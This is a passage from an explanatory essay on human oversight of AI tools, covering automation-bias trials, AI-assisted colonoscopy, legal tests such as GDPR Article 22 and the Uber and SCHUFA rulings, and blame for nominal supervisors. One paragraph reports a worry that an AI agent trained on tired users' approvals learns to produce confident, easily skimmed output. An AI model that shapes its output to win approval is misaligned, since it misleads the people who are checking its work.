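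The trial was small, and the tool's decline was much steeper than most real faults would cause. All participants met the blocks in the same order. The researchers also can't tell whether the wrong recommendations or the mismatched displays contributed more to the result in the last block. Participants had no patient to examine and no other clinical information, which made the task harder than a real consultation, but they also worked without the interruptions and time pressure of a clinic.

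### Colonoscopy without the software

In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes any adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Software can mark suspicious spots on the screen as she works. Doctors who get used to these marks may lose practice and become worse at finding adenomas without them, which is the problem that concerned Bainbridge.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI software for colonoscopy in late 2021. From then on, the date of the examination determined whether the software was on or off. The 19 doctors studied had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of their colonoscopies in the three months before the software arrived, and in 22.4% of those they performed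 without it in the three months afterwards. The 95% confidence interval for this six-point drop runs from 1.6 to 10.5 points, and the drop remained after adjusting for the patients' age and sex.

Comparing two periods is a serious weakness of the study, because anything else that changed between autumn and winter could have caused the drop. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. They performed 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, compared with 795 in the first. Doctors may have hurried, or the new patients may have had fewer adenomas. The researchers had no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which could have shown whether they hurried.

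Detection was also unexpectedly low with the software on. Budzyń and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which such software raised detection by about eight percentage points. In Poland, though, doctors who used it in the second period found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, fewer than they had found without it a few months earlier. Exposure to AI could have made the doctors less attentive even when it was on, or the patients or workload could have changed. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review, adds seasonal variation as a possible explanation. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), the clinical AI researcher Venet Osmani cautions against concluding that AI alone caused the decline.

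Even if AI was the cause, "deskilling" may be the wrong word. The doctors averaged 27.6 years of experience, and three months is a short time to lose a skill. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors became less motivated and less focused. They cite one experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less when they used AI during colonoscopy, and another in which doctors reading mammograms detected fewer cancers when they expected AI support.

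*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) found no such decline in a Norwegian trial. The researchers followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before the doctors had the software, while they used it and after the researchers removed it. The researchers measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least five millimetres.

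| Doctors | Before the software | With the software | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with 100 to 1,000 previous colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The only significant change was the less experienced doctors' improvement while they had the software. But the trial can't rule out a moderate loss of skill. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28% to about 23%. The less experienced doctors were still learning, so ordinary progress could have hidden a loss, and some performed only a few colonoscopies in the last phase.

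Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Both results could be right if doctors recover from the decline once they have to rely on themselves again. That would be good news for a doctor whose software breaks down for a month, but less so for one who supervises a tool every day and never works without it long enough to recover.

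A third study, by Okumura and colleagues, found that doctors' detection without the software did not decline over three years. The commentary *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls this a reassuring signal, though Pedersen and colleagues note that doctors may improve or decline for other reasons over such a long period. None of the three studies measured how well doctors catch the software's errors while it is running, which is the supervisor's job.

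### What the remedies achieve

Making people judge before they see the AI's output has had mixed results. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) found that cognitive forcing reduced people's reliance on wrong AI advice more than simple explanations did, although participants liked the most effective designs least. Judging first failed in the heart-sound trial. Schlicker and colleagues think it may still help to preserve diagnostic skills, though it takes extra time. It would make some tools pointless, since a doctor who wrote her own note before reading the AI scribe's draft would not need the draft.

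Explanations of a tool's output do not consistently reduce automation bias and occasionally increase trust in wrong recommendations, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that language models' suggestions helped less experienced doctors, but that biased suggestions removed much of the benefit, and adding the model's step-by-step reasoning did not restore it. This is not very surprising, because the reasoning comes from the same model that made the mistake.

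Mitchell and colleagues worry that training could make the problem worse. If a maker trains its AI agent on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever sounds confident and is easy to skim, the agent will learn to produce more output like that. This is plausible, but they present no experiment showing it happens.

A confidence display has produced the best result of any remedy. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial of 72 AI-trained physicians. Its design was much like the Pakistani trial's, with deliberate errors in three of six ChatGPT recommendations. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a coloured traffic light. The rating averaged assessments by three language models from different families. This group's reasoning scores were 7.6 percentage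 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

The trial tested the two kinds of information together, so it doesn't show which one helped. The rating for each case seems more likely to have helped, because it shows a physician which cases to check closely, while a general accuracy figure may only have encouraged deference in the heart-sound trial. But if the three models make the same mistake as ChatGPT, the traffic light will be green, and the physician may check that case less carefully than she would have without it.

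Training is the usual recommendation, but the two ChatGPT trials provide little evidence of whether it works, because all the participants had received it and neither trial included untrained physicians for comparison. The Pakistani results do show that faulty advice could still mislead physicians after 20 hours of instruction. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites research suggesting that doctors gain more from language models when they are also trained in AI literacy, but this doesn't necessarily mean that they become better at rejecting bad advice.

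Mitchell and colleagues propose rotating supervisors between tasks, or between work with and without AI, to prevent fatigue and preserve skill. The World Economic Forum article makes a similar case, comparing this to requiring pilots to fly regularly without autopilot. Neither provides evidence from a trial. In the Polish study, doctors performed nearly half of their colonoscopies without the software in the second period. Few employers would offer that much unaided practice, and if AI caused the drop in detection, even this amount did not prevent it.

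Seeded errors can help supervisors catch real errors, as well as measure how many they miss, because they make errors less rare. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a supervisor who misses one could be given a break, a different task or retraining. The evidence that seeding errors keeps people alert comes mainly from laboratory searches of X-rayed baggage. Wolfe and colleagues reported in 2007 that short bursts of practice with frequent targets and full feedback helped people find rare targets afterwards. A hospital could try the same with an AI scribe's drafts, for example with ten minutes of error-filled notes at the start of a shift. Mitchell and colleagues warn that using seeded errors to track supervisors' performance is also workplace surveillance, which employers could use for other purposes.

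### Supervisors who catch errors

Supervision works reasonably well in some settings. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* describes a randomised trial of AMIE, a medical language model from Google, with general cardiologists. The cardiologists reported clinically significant hallucinations (invented or unsupported statements) in 6.5% of AMIE's responses. Cardiologists supervising the model usually identified the hallucinations, and the combination led to fewer errors overall and assessments that evaluators preferred. The true hallucination rate may be higher, since the 6.5% includes only those the cardiologists noticed.

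The cardiologists had something to check the model against. For example, when AMIE stated that a heart scan showed a particular abnormality of the muscle, a cardiologist could find the error by reading the scan report, which did not explicitly say this. The cardiologists could also question the model, and found that it corrected itself when they asked about a hallucination. The participants in the heart-sound trial saw only the word "normal" or "abnormal", and could test it only by making the same difficult judgement themselves.

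Errors were also fairly frequent, at about one response in fifteen, which may have kept the cardiologists alert. The two trials differ in many other ways, so we can't tell from comparing them which of these conditions matters most. Ease of checking probably does, given the finding that people defer more when checking is harder.

Some of an AI scribe's errors are harder to catch than others. A doctor can check a wrong "no known allergies" against the patient's record in seconds, but she will notice a missing symptom only if she remembers the patient mentioning it or listens to the recording again.

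## Legal tests of whether a person really decided

Some laws treat a decision as the machine's if the person who signed it had no real involvement in making it. The decision may then be unlawful, or the person it affects may gain a right to an explanation or a fresh review. These laws therefore treat the decision of a supervisor who never looked differently from that of one who looked but missed the error, even though both leave the same approval on file.

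These rules mostly govern whether an organisation may decide in this way, not who pays for the harm. Suppose a bank's software recommends refusing a loan, and a clerk approves the refusal without opening the file. A regulator can fine the bank or make it change its procedure, even if the applicant lost nothing. To get compensation, the applicant must bring a separate claim. Under Article 82 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, she must show that the bank broke the rules, that she suffered damage and that the breach caused it. A breach may also be useful evidence in a negligence claim. The duties fall almost entirely on the organisation, so a finding against the bank neither punishes nor clears the clerk.

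### Article 22 and the token gesture

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The preamble's examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without any human intervention. An organisation may still decide automatically if a contract with the person makes this necessary, legislation authorises it or the person explicitly consents. Even with a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

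The *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017) treat a decision as solely automated under Article 22 if an employee routinely applies the software's profiles without any real influence on the result. The Article 29 Working Party, the joint advisory body of the EU's data protection authorities, thereby rejected a literal reading of "solely", which would let an organisation escape Article 22 by having an employee click once.

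*Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, from Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), uses the same standard. Oversight must be meaningful "rather than just a token gesture". The person needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data, which a supervisor who sees only a score can't do. The organisation should record how far people are involved and at what stage.

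This comes close to the causal power and epistemic access that Sterz and colleagues require of an effective supervisor. But it sets no minimum review time and no share of errors that the supervisor must catch. Guidelines also don't bind the courts, which ultimately decide what Article 22 means.

### When the score is the decision

SCHUFA is a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and supplies the scores to lenders. One lender refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held on her and to erase some of it. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the individual factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

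The data protection commissioner in Hesse declined to act against SCHUFA. OQ went to an administrative court, which asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) whether calculating a score could itself be an automated decision. The CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment, answers yes, in these steps:

1. Article 22 applies if there is a decision, if it rests solely on automated processing, and if it has legal or similarly significant effects.
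2. The GDPR doesn't define "decision", but the word is broad enough to include the result of a creditworthiness calculation.
3. SCHUFA's calculation is automated profiling, which nobody disputed.
4. According to the German court's findings, a bank that receives too low a score refuses the loan in almost all cases. The score therefore affects the applicant significantly.
5. If a score plays a determining role in the granting of credit, calculating it is therefore a decision under Article 22.

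The CJEU also worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the logic behind the score, because it had decided nothing, and the bank could not explain it, because it generally doesn't have that information. Two companies could then avoid Article 22 by dividing the work between them.

The outcome depended on how strongly lenders rely on the score. The court didn't examine what the bank's employees did, and they may have read every file. A bank therefore can't change the outcome by adding a clerk who almost always follows the score. But the judgment sets no percentage at which reliance becomes "strong", and a low override rate may only mean that the score is accurate.

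The ruling's meaning is less clear for a hospital that runs its own triage software. The hospital controls both the software and the decision, so it can't send a patient back and forth between two companies. The phrase "determining role" might still fit, but the argument about a gap in protection is weaker. A maker that only sells scoring software also differs from SCHUFA, which calculated the scores of identifiable people itself.

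Under this judgment, scores of this kind are unlawful unless an exception applies. The court did not ban credit scoring or award OQ any money, and it left the German court to decide whether German legislation provided an exception. The German court had serious doubts, because the legislation regulated how companies use scores but not how they create them.

### Uber's two reviewers

The best-known ruling on a human reviewer concerns four Uber drivers whose accounts the company had closed for alleged fraud. Software first used dozens of rules to look for signs of fraud. According to WageIndicator's case summary *March 2021*, two employees of Uber's risk team then had to agree before the company closed an account. Under Uber's internal protocols, they had to consider other facts as well as the software's information. On paper, this process involved more human supervision than most clinics give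 an AI scribe.

The court of first instance accepted that people had made the decisions. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed about three of the four drivers. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* explains that Uber had not shown how its employees influenced the outcome, and that nothing suggested it had contacted these drivers or let them give their side. The judges added, in a passage quoted in TaxiPoint's *Uber and Ola Cabs lose fresh data rights ruling*, that Uber had not made clear the employees' qualifications and level of knowledge. They concluded that the human review was not "much more than a purely symbolic act", in the translation given by Fountain Court Chambers, one of whose barristers had advised the drivers' lawyer.

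Uber had interviewed the fourth driver before it closed his account, and this was enough to make real human intervention plausible. An interview is sensible evidence to look for, because it may give the reviewers information that the software lacks. It is not conclusive, since a company can hold an interview after it has already decided.

Uber lost because it offered too little evidence that its employees had done more than click without reading. The judges did not establish that this was all the employees had done. A company with careful reviewers and poor records could lose in the same way, which seems harsh on the reviewers but fair to the driver, who cannot find out what happened in the company's office. Uber maintained that its process included meaningful human review, and stressed that the case concerned a few British drivers whose accounts it had closed between 2018 and 2020.

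Eurofound, the EU agency for living and working conditions, records €584,000 in penalty payments in October 2023 because Uber had not complied with the ruling. The payments were not compensation for lost work.

In a newer Dutch case, described in WIE International's *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, an extract from the summons, a foundation seeks damages for drivers in seven countries because Uber allegedly sets pay and allocates rides in breach of Article 22. Economists commissioned by the foundation made a preliminary estimate that 48% of the drivers in a Dutch dataset came to earn less per hour, with an average drop of €7,508 a year. Uber can contest both the size of the loss and its cause. The three deactivated drivers didn't have to prove either to show that Uber had broken Article 22.

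Metikoš (2023) points out in *Leg het me nog één keer uit* that the Amsterdam ruling also limited the right to an explanation to solely automated decisions. A driver therefore loses that right if the company adds a competent reviewer, even though an algorithm may have shaped most of the decision. Metikoš prefers the broader reading of Austria's data protection authority, which granted such a request in 2020 although the decision was not fully automated. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act has since narrowed the gap by giving people a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on a high-risk system's output, even when a human makes the decision.

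### Britain allows more and asks for safeguards

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 wrote the regulators' reading into UK law. A decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone assessing this must consider how far the decision relies on profiling. Ministers can specify by regulation what does or doesn't count as meaningful.

The same Act made the test less important. It replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which generally allow solely automated decisions if the organisation tells people about the decision and enables them to respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, including a clinic's health data. The change took effect on 5 February 2026 and does not apply to earlier decisions, according to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*.

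In the EU, a finding that the reviewer was a formality usually makes the decision unlawful unless an exception applies. In Britain, the same finding often means only that the organisation must provide the safeguards. A British employer can admit that its software rejects applicants and still comply with these provisions if it offers them a proper appeal. This may encourage employers to be honest about who decides, but it also weakens their incentive to have someone review the application before the rejection goes out.

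The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, opened a consultation on its interpretation on 31 March 2026. The draft, ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), will replace the earlier guidance once finalised and will inform a statutory code of practice. The regulator describes the new approach as "a right of challenge with safeguards", according to Inside Privacy. Legal commentary from Chambers and Partners adds that the person must be able to influence the decision before it takes effect, so a recruiter who first opens an application after the candidate complains was not involved in rejecting it.

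Some employers seem not to know whether their decisions legally count as made by a person. According to A&O Shearman, the ICO spoke to more than 30 employers about recruitment tools and found that they often relied on the tools alone, without effective human oversight. That sample can't represent the whole country, but an impact assessment by the ICO (2026) also cites evidence that organisations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

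### Two Californian rules

California defines human involvement more precisely than the EU or Britain does. Its privacy agency completed rules on automated decision-making technology in September 2025. They cover significant decisions about lending, housing, education, work and health care made by businesses above certain thresholds. The rules took effect on 1 January 2026, but businesses already using the technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the requirements for it.

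The rules apply if a business uses a tool's output to decide without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret and use the output, analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision. If nobody meets all three conditions, the business may still use the tool, but it must notify people in advance, explain the tool's role on request and, with some exceptions, let them opt out.

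An earlier draft also covered tools whose output was a key factor in a person's decision, but the agency dropped that part in 2025. The dropped wording resembled the SCHUFA test because a tool's influence could have brought the tool under the rules even if a person had reviewed the case properly.

The other rule, California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, covers health insurance and has been in force since 1 January 2025. It bars an insurer's AI, algorithm or other software tool from denying, delaying or changing care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues may do so. That person must consider the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances.

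This would rule out the process that Rucker and colleagues described at Cigna, if their account is right, because a doctor who can't see a patient's records can't consider her history. Calling the process a simple comparison of codes would not help Cigna much, since the Act also covers software that isn't AI. However, the Act has a large gap, because many Americans have health cover that their employer funds directly, and federal law largely keeps states from regulating those plans.

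State authorities enforce both Californian rules. Neither gives a patient or applicant an express right to damages because the reviewer was a formality.

### What the AI Act demands for the overseer

Articles 14 and 26 of the EU's AI Act require makers and deploying organisations to equip the supervising person in advance, rather than testing afterwards whether she decided. The articles apply to high-risk systems, and Article 6(3) excludes some narrow tools from that category.

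Article 14 mainly concerns the design of the system. The maker must enable the supervisor, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to do the following:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene or stop the system safely

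Article 26 requires the deploying organisation to choose supervisors with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. The Polish newspaper Gazeta Prawna explains why training isn't enough. An employee may understand the tool but have no right to reject its output, or may have that right but work for a company that treats every departure from the tool as a mistake. McClune (2026) similarly argues in the opinion piece *AI's human in the loop means you* that workplace systems penalise the person who should be able to override them under the Act.

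McClune also complains that nobody says how to achieve or enforce this oversight. The complaint is fair about method, since the Act sets no maximum caseload or minimum catch rate, but it goes too far about enforcement. An organisation that breaches Article 26 risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For smaller companies, the limit is the lower of the two.

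For remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a public place, Article 14 also requires two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. Separate checks matter because a second person who only confirms the first one's view adds little, as the Detroit line-up showed. But EU or national lawmakers can exempt the police if they consider the requirement disproportionate, and a false match in police use can lead to an arrest.

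These duties don't bind anyone yet, because EU legislators postponed them in 2026, to December 2027 for Annex III systems and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products. But Article 22 of the GDPR already applies, so an employer in the EU can't wait until then to give its reviewers real authority.

| Rule | What the person must know | What she must be able to do | What she must actually do |
|---|---|---|---|
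| GDPR Article 22, as regulators read it | Enough to judge the case competently | Change the decision | Consider all the relevant data and influence the result |
| Amsterdam ruling on Uber | Enough for the task, with evidence of her qualifications | Influence the outcome | Take a part that the company can prove, such as hearing the driver |
| UK GDPR Articles 22A to 22D | Not specified in the Act | Change the decision before it takes effect | Take an active and genuine part |
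| California's privacy rules | How to interpret and use the output | Make or change the decision | Analyse the output and other relevant information |
| California's insurance law | The clinical issues, as a licensed professional | Decide on medical necessity herself | Consider the doctor's recommendation, the history and the individual case |
| AI Act Articles 14 and 26 | The system's abilities and limits, and the risk of automation bias | Disregard, override or stop the system | Oversee its use, with no set standard for each case |

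A doctor could meet the requirement in every row and still miss half of the tool's errors. She could be competent, read the whole file, have full authority and still defer to a wrong recommendation, as many participants did in the heart-sound trial. The rules test whether she took part in the decision, but none of them requires the organisation to measure whether her involvement improved it.

### Green's objection

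Ben Green, a researcher on technology and public policy, thinks this omission defeats the purpose of such rules. For *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies that prescribe human oversight of government algorithms. Some restrict solely automated decisions, some insist that officials keep their discretion, and some require their input to be "meaningful". His argument runs roughly as follows:

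1. These policies allow governments to use risky algorithms on the assumption that people will correct the errors.
2. Research shows that people can't do this reliably.
3. The policies therefore make flawed tools look safe enough to use, without fixing them.
4. When a tool causes harm, the agency and the vendor can point to the person who was supposed to catch the error.

In 2016 Wisconsin's supreme court let judges consider a commercial risk score called COMPAS when sentencing offenders, as long as the score wasn't the deciding factor and judges received written warnings about its limits. Because COMPAS's developer kept its method secret, the court was relying on judges to discount a score without knowing how it was calculated.

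Green would move the burden from the individual to the institution. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and give evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public would review these justifications, and the agency could go ahead only after democratic approval. The agency could not rely on officials to catch the tool's errors without evidence that they do.

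Green's claim about what people can do is too general, because supervision worked much better for the AMIE cardiologists than in the heart-sound trial. But this variation supports his remedy, since an agency can't know which result to expect without testing.

Others accept much of his diagnosis but would rebuild oversight rather than make it so hard to approve. *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence*, by the legal scholar Johann Laux (2024), proposes treating overseers as fallible too. They would have to justify their decisions, share them with others and hold limited mandates, and courts could review their actions. Gaube and colleagues would divide the work among several people, as in their radiology example, so that a tired doctor is not the only safeguard. They judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe, and accept that it cannot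 address every risk.

The legal tests partly address the criticism that oversight rules legitimise poor tools. After the Amsterdam ruling, Uber could no longer point to its two reviewers to present those three deactivations as human decisions. But the drivers had to sue first, and the ruling came at least two years after they had lost their accounts. Most people rejected by a tool will never learn enough to bring such a case.

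A practical objection to Green's proposal is that delay can also do harm. Suppose unaided officials decide 15% of benefit claims wrongly, and officials with a tool decide 8% wrongly even though they miss most of the tool's errors. An agency that waits for proof of good oversight would leave more people with wrong decisions in the meantime. Nobody required proof that the old procedure worked, either. This is a good reason to compare the tool with what it replaces instead of demanding near-perfect supervision. However, the agency would know these error rates only if it had run a trial, which is close to what Green asks for.

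Before adopting a tool, an agency could gather part of the evidence by seeding errors and checking whether supervisors catch them. It would have to repeat the test, because supervisors may become less careful as the tool improves. Green's final step is harder to apply to businesses. A public agency can submit its results to elected representatives, but a private clinic is not accountable to voters, so its regulator or insurer would have to demand the results instead.

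## Whether a nominal supervisor deserves the blame

The Amsterdam judges who found Uber's human review little more than symbolic did not say whether its two reviewers had behaved badly. The case concerned the company's procedure. But a driver who loses his account may well want to know whether to be angry with the people who approved the deactivation. That is a moral question, which a court's decision about fines or compensation does not settle.

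### The argument for blame

Suppose a benefits agency uses a tool that compares claimants' declared income with tax records and proposes to stop payments when the two don't match. Ruth, a caseworker, has to approve each proposal. One day the tool confuses two men with the same name, Ruth approves, and a father of two can't pay his rent. The case against her is simple:

1. Ruth accepted the role of reviewer.
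2. The role included catching the tool's errors.
3. This error was catchable.
4. Ruth did not catch it.
5. So Ruth is to blame for the harm.

In many jobs this argument is right. Suppose Ruth had twenty cases a day, the tax record in front of her and the power to reject a proposal. If she approved the father's case unread, she couldn't excuse herself by saying the tool made the mistake, because the agency paid her to catch such mistakes.

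The argument is weaker if Ruth lacked the time, information or authority that real supervision requires. Suppose she has the workload from the earlier calculation: 300 cases a day, six of them wrong, and time to check 60. She could have caught any single error by opening the file that contained it. But if she picks her 60 files at random, the chance that they include all six errors is about one in 19,000. An investigator who starts from the father's complaint sees one file and a six-minute check, so the error looks easy to catch. Ruth had no way of knowing that she should open that file. She may still be at fault for how she chose, for example if she always took the shortest files.

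Ruth could not have caught the error without the right information. If her screen shows a name and a mismatch but no dates of birth, she can't see that there are two men. A colleague with the full tax record could spot the mix-up in seconds, and after the event people easily assume that Ruth could have too.

A reviewer without authority may even have caught the error, which would make the fourth premise false. Perhaps Ruth noticed the mix-up and reported it, but only another department could stop the suspension, and it went ahead with her name on it.

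The first two premises depend on what she agreed to do. If she accepted a job with 40 cases a day and the agency later raised the number to 300, her agreement doesn't automatically cover the larger job. An employer also can't create a moral duty to do the impossible by writing it into a job description. In *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, Htin makes a similar point about regulators, that a rule requiring a task people can't reliably perform in effect requires them to breach their duty.

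Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion doesn't quite follow, because careful people also miss catchable errors, as many participants did in the heart-sound trial. The argument also needs the premise that Ruth took less care than others could reasonably expect of someone in her position.

### Three Mile Island and the moral crumple zone

People often blame the supervisor without checking these premises. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for an automated system they had little control over. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, but a moral crumple zone protects the technology's reputation because the nearest human operator absorbs the blame.

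Elish opens with the safety driver of an Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018, but her main cases are older. On 28 March 1979, maintenance workers at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania tried to clear a clogged pipe and accidentally cut off part of the cooling system. The reactor shut down automatically, but a relief valve then stuck open and cooling water drained away. A backup supply did not work because workers had left its valves closed after a test two days earlier, and nothing in the control room showed this. The operators had no direct reading of the reactor's water level, so they inferred it from another tank. Because that tank stayed full, they concluded that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. More than a third of the reactor's core melted.

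Within two weeks, the Los Angeles Times ran a front-page headline blaming the accident mainly on human error. A presidential commission found systemic problems, but also wrote that the accident would have been minor except for human failures. That may be true, but the accident would probably also have been minor if the valve had closed or the control room had displayed the water level. Elish accepts that the operators made things worse. She objects that the focus on them hid the role of people with more control, such as the managers who had known about trouble with the pipe for weeks and kept the reactor running.

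Elish's second case fits her idea less well. In 2009 ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447, the autopilot handed over control, and one of the pilots raised the nose when he should have lowered it. All 228 people on board died. Elish thinks the pilots had enough information to react, so the argument for blame is stronger here than at Three Mile Island. But two of the three pilots had mostly flown highly automated planes, and the stall alarm misled them because it stopped when the plane's angle became extreme and sounded again whenever a pilot began to correct it.

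This case also shows why Elish regards a moral crumple zone as more than a scapegoat. Under the certification standards she describes, an autopilot counts as working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the handover then goes wrong, the pilot is the only part of the system that can have failed. Likewise, if the maker of an AI tool requires a clinician to review every output, any error that reaches a patient counts as a failed review, even if the required review was unrealistic.

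Operators don't always take the blame. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a computerised radiation machine, gave massive overdoses in six known accidents, and the press and the lawsuits focused on the machine and its manufacturer. Elish points out that the accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already traced the fault to the software. The technicians could learn of the fault only from patients who felt pain. An AI scribe's mistakes may come to light just as slowly, which leaves time for a proper inquiry. But the doctor's name is on the note from the start, which makes the doctor easy to blame before an inquiry finds the cause.

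A supervisor can also attract blame whatever she does. Htin describes social workers who use predictive tools in child welfare. People blame them for ignoring the data if they override the tool and a tragedy follows, and for enforcing the tool's bias if they follow it and it discriminates. Blame that depends only on how a case turned out is a poor measure of how well the social worker did her job.

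### The responsibility gap

A supervisor is a moral crumple zone only if someone else had more control. Matthias (2004) argues in *The responsibility gap* that with learning machines there may be no such person. He starts from the view that a person is responsible for an outcome only if she knew the relevant facts and could choose between alternatives.

This works well with ordinary products. If you burn down your house while using a candle normally, you are responsible, but if the candle explodes, its maker is, because no one expects candles to explode. The manual, or common knowledge in the case of a candle, lets the user predict the product's behavior well enough to control it and so be responsible for its use.

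A machine that learns while people use it upsets this arrangement. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The building's staff gave no command that caused the delay. The manufacturer could not have predicted it, because the lift had changed its own settings since leaving the factory. Matthias concludes that blaming either would be unjust, because neither party both controlled and foresaw what the lift did.

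This conclusion depends on how precisely someone has to foresee a harm to be blamed for it. A clinic whose scribe gets 2% of notes wrong can't know which note will hurt a patient, but it can know that some will be wrong, and it decides how much time doctors have to check them. Matthias considers such statistical knowledge and dismisses it because it doesn't guarantee against errors, but we don't usually require a guarantee. Someone who drives on worn tyres is to blame for the resulting crash even if she couldn't have predicted which bend it would happen on. Matthias also allows that the lift's maker might be responsible for selling it without a warning about its dangers. A real gap remains for errors of a kind that nobody could reasonably have expected, which is a much smaller category than errors that nobody predicted individually.

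In a moral crumple zone, blame falls on the wrong person, while in a responsibility gap it can't fairly fall on anyone. The investigators of Three Mile Island could find managers who had ignored a problem, but even a longer inquiry into the lift would find nobody to blame. Society would then have to spread the cost, for example through insurance or taxation, or stop using such machines. Companies that want to avoid blame have a reason to say that nobody could have known, so claims of a responsibility gap deserve some suspicion.

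An organisation might try to close the responsibility gap by adding a supervisor. Matthias discusses a tool that diagnoses lung cancer in remote areas without a senior pathologist. An expert could verify every diagnosis and take responsibility for it, but he says that if an expert were available for every machine, nobody would need the machine. This is too strong for an AI scribe, because checking a note can take less time than writing one. But if the supervisor can't really check anything, the organisation gives people someone to blame without giving anyone control, and the gap becomes a moral crumple zone.

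### Three reviewers with the same useless check

A supervisor who could do nothing at the moment of the error may still have done something wrong earlier. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, use the example of a drunk driver. She may be too drunk to control the car when it crashes, but we trace her responsibility back to her decision to drink when she knew she would drive. They apply the same reasoning to a pilot, who should check before a flight whether the plane's systems will let him do what he ought to do. If he could have checked and didn't, he may be responsible for an accident that he could no longer prevent once he was in the air.

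A nominal supervisor's earlier fault might be accepting or staying in a role she knew was empty. Suppose the benefits agency gives its reviewers a panel labelled "tax record" that only repeats the data the tool has already used, instead of showing the tax record. Nobody can detect a mix-up between two people by reading it. Three reviewers each approve a wrongful suspension with this panel in front of them.

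Ruth reads every panel carefully and believes that she is checking the tool against an independent source. She isn't to blame for the harm unless she had good reason to suspect the panel. She could reasonably conclude from two years without a mismatch that the tool is accurate, even if such a record might seem odd. A caseworker also can't have the software inspected the way a pilot can ask engineers to inspect a plane. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that designers must not make such inquiries unduly difficult, and whoever put a false label on the panel did that.

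Daniel compares a panel with the real tax record, discovers the problem and writes to his manager, who tells him to carry on, and he does. The manager now knows about the problem and has the power to fix the panel, so most of the blame for later harm should shift to the manager. But Daniel keeps signing, and the agency keeps telling claimants in its letters that an officer has reviewed their case. If he could safely mark his approvals "not verified" or write to the agency's auditor, he ought to. Resigning might achieve less, since the agency would probably replace him with someone like Ruth. One email in three years is a weak protest, though he doesn't have to ruin himself to avoid blame.

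Clare makes the same discovery and says nothing, because the job is easy and well paid. We can blame her for helping to maintain a false assurance, but not for failing to catch the error, which she had no means of catching at her desk. Her silence may have made no difference if the manager would have ignored her as he ignored Daniel, but she didn't know that when she kept quiet. His likely indifference reduces the harm we can attribute to her silence, but does little to excuse it. Fear would be a better excuse. Many people would judge her less harshly if her right to live in the country depended on the job, or if she had seen the agency punish Daniel.

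If knowledge increases blame, as comparing the three suggests, a supervisor has a reason not to look too closely. The answer is to treat deliberate ignorance much like knowledge. A reviewer who suspects that the panel is useless and avoids testing it is closer to Clare than to Ruth.

### How responsible supervisors feel

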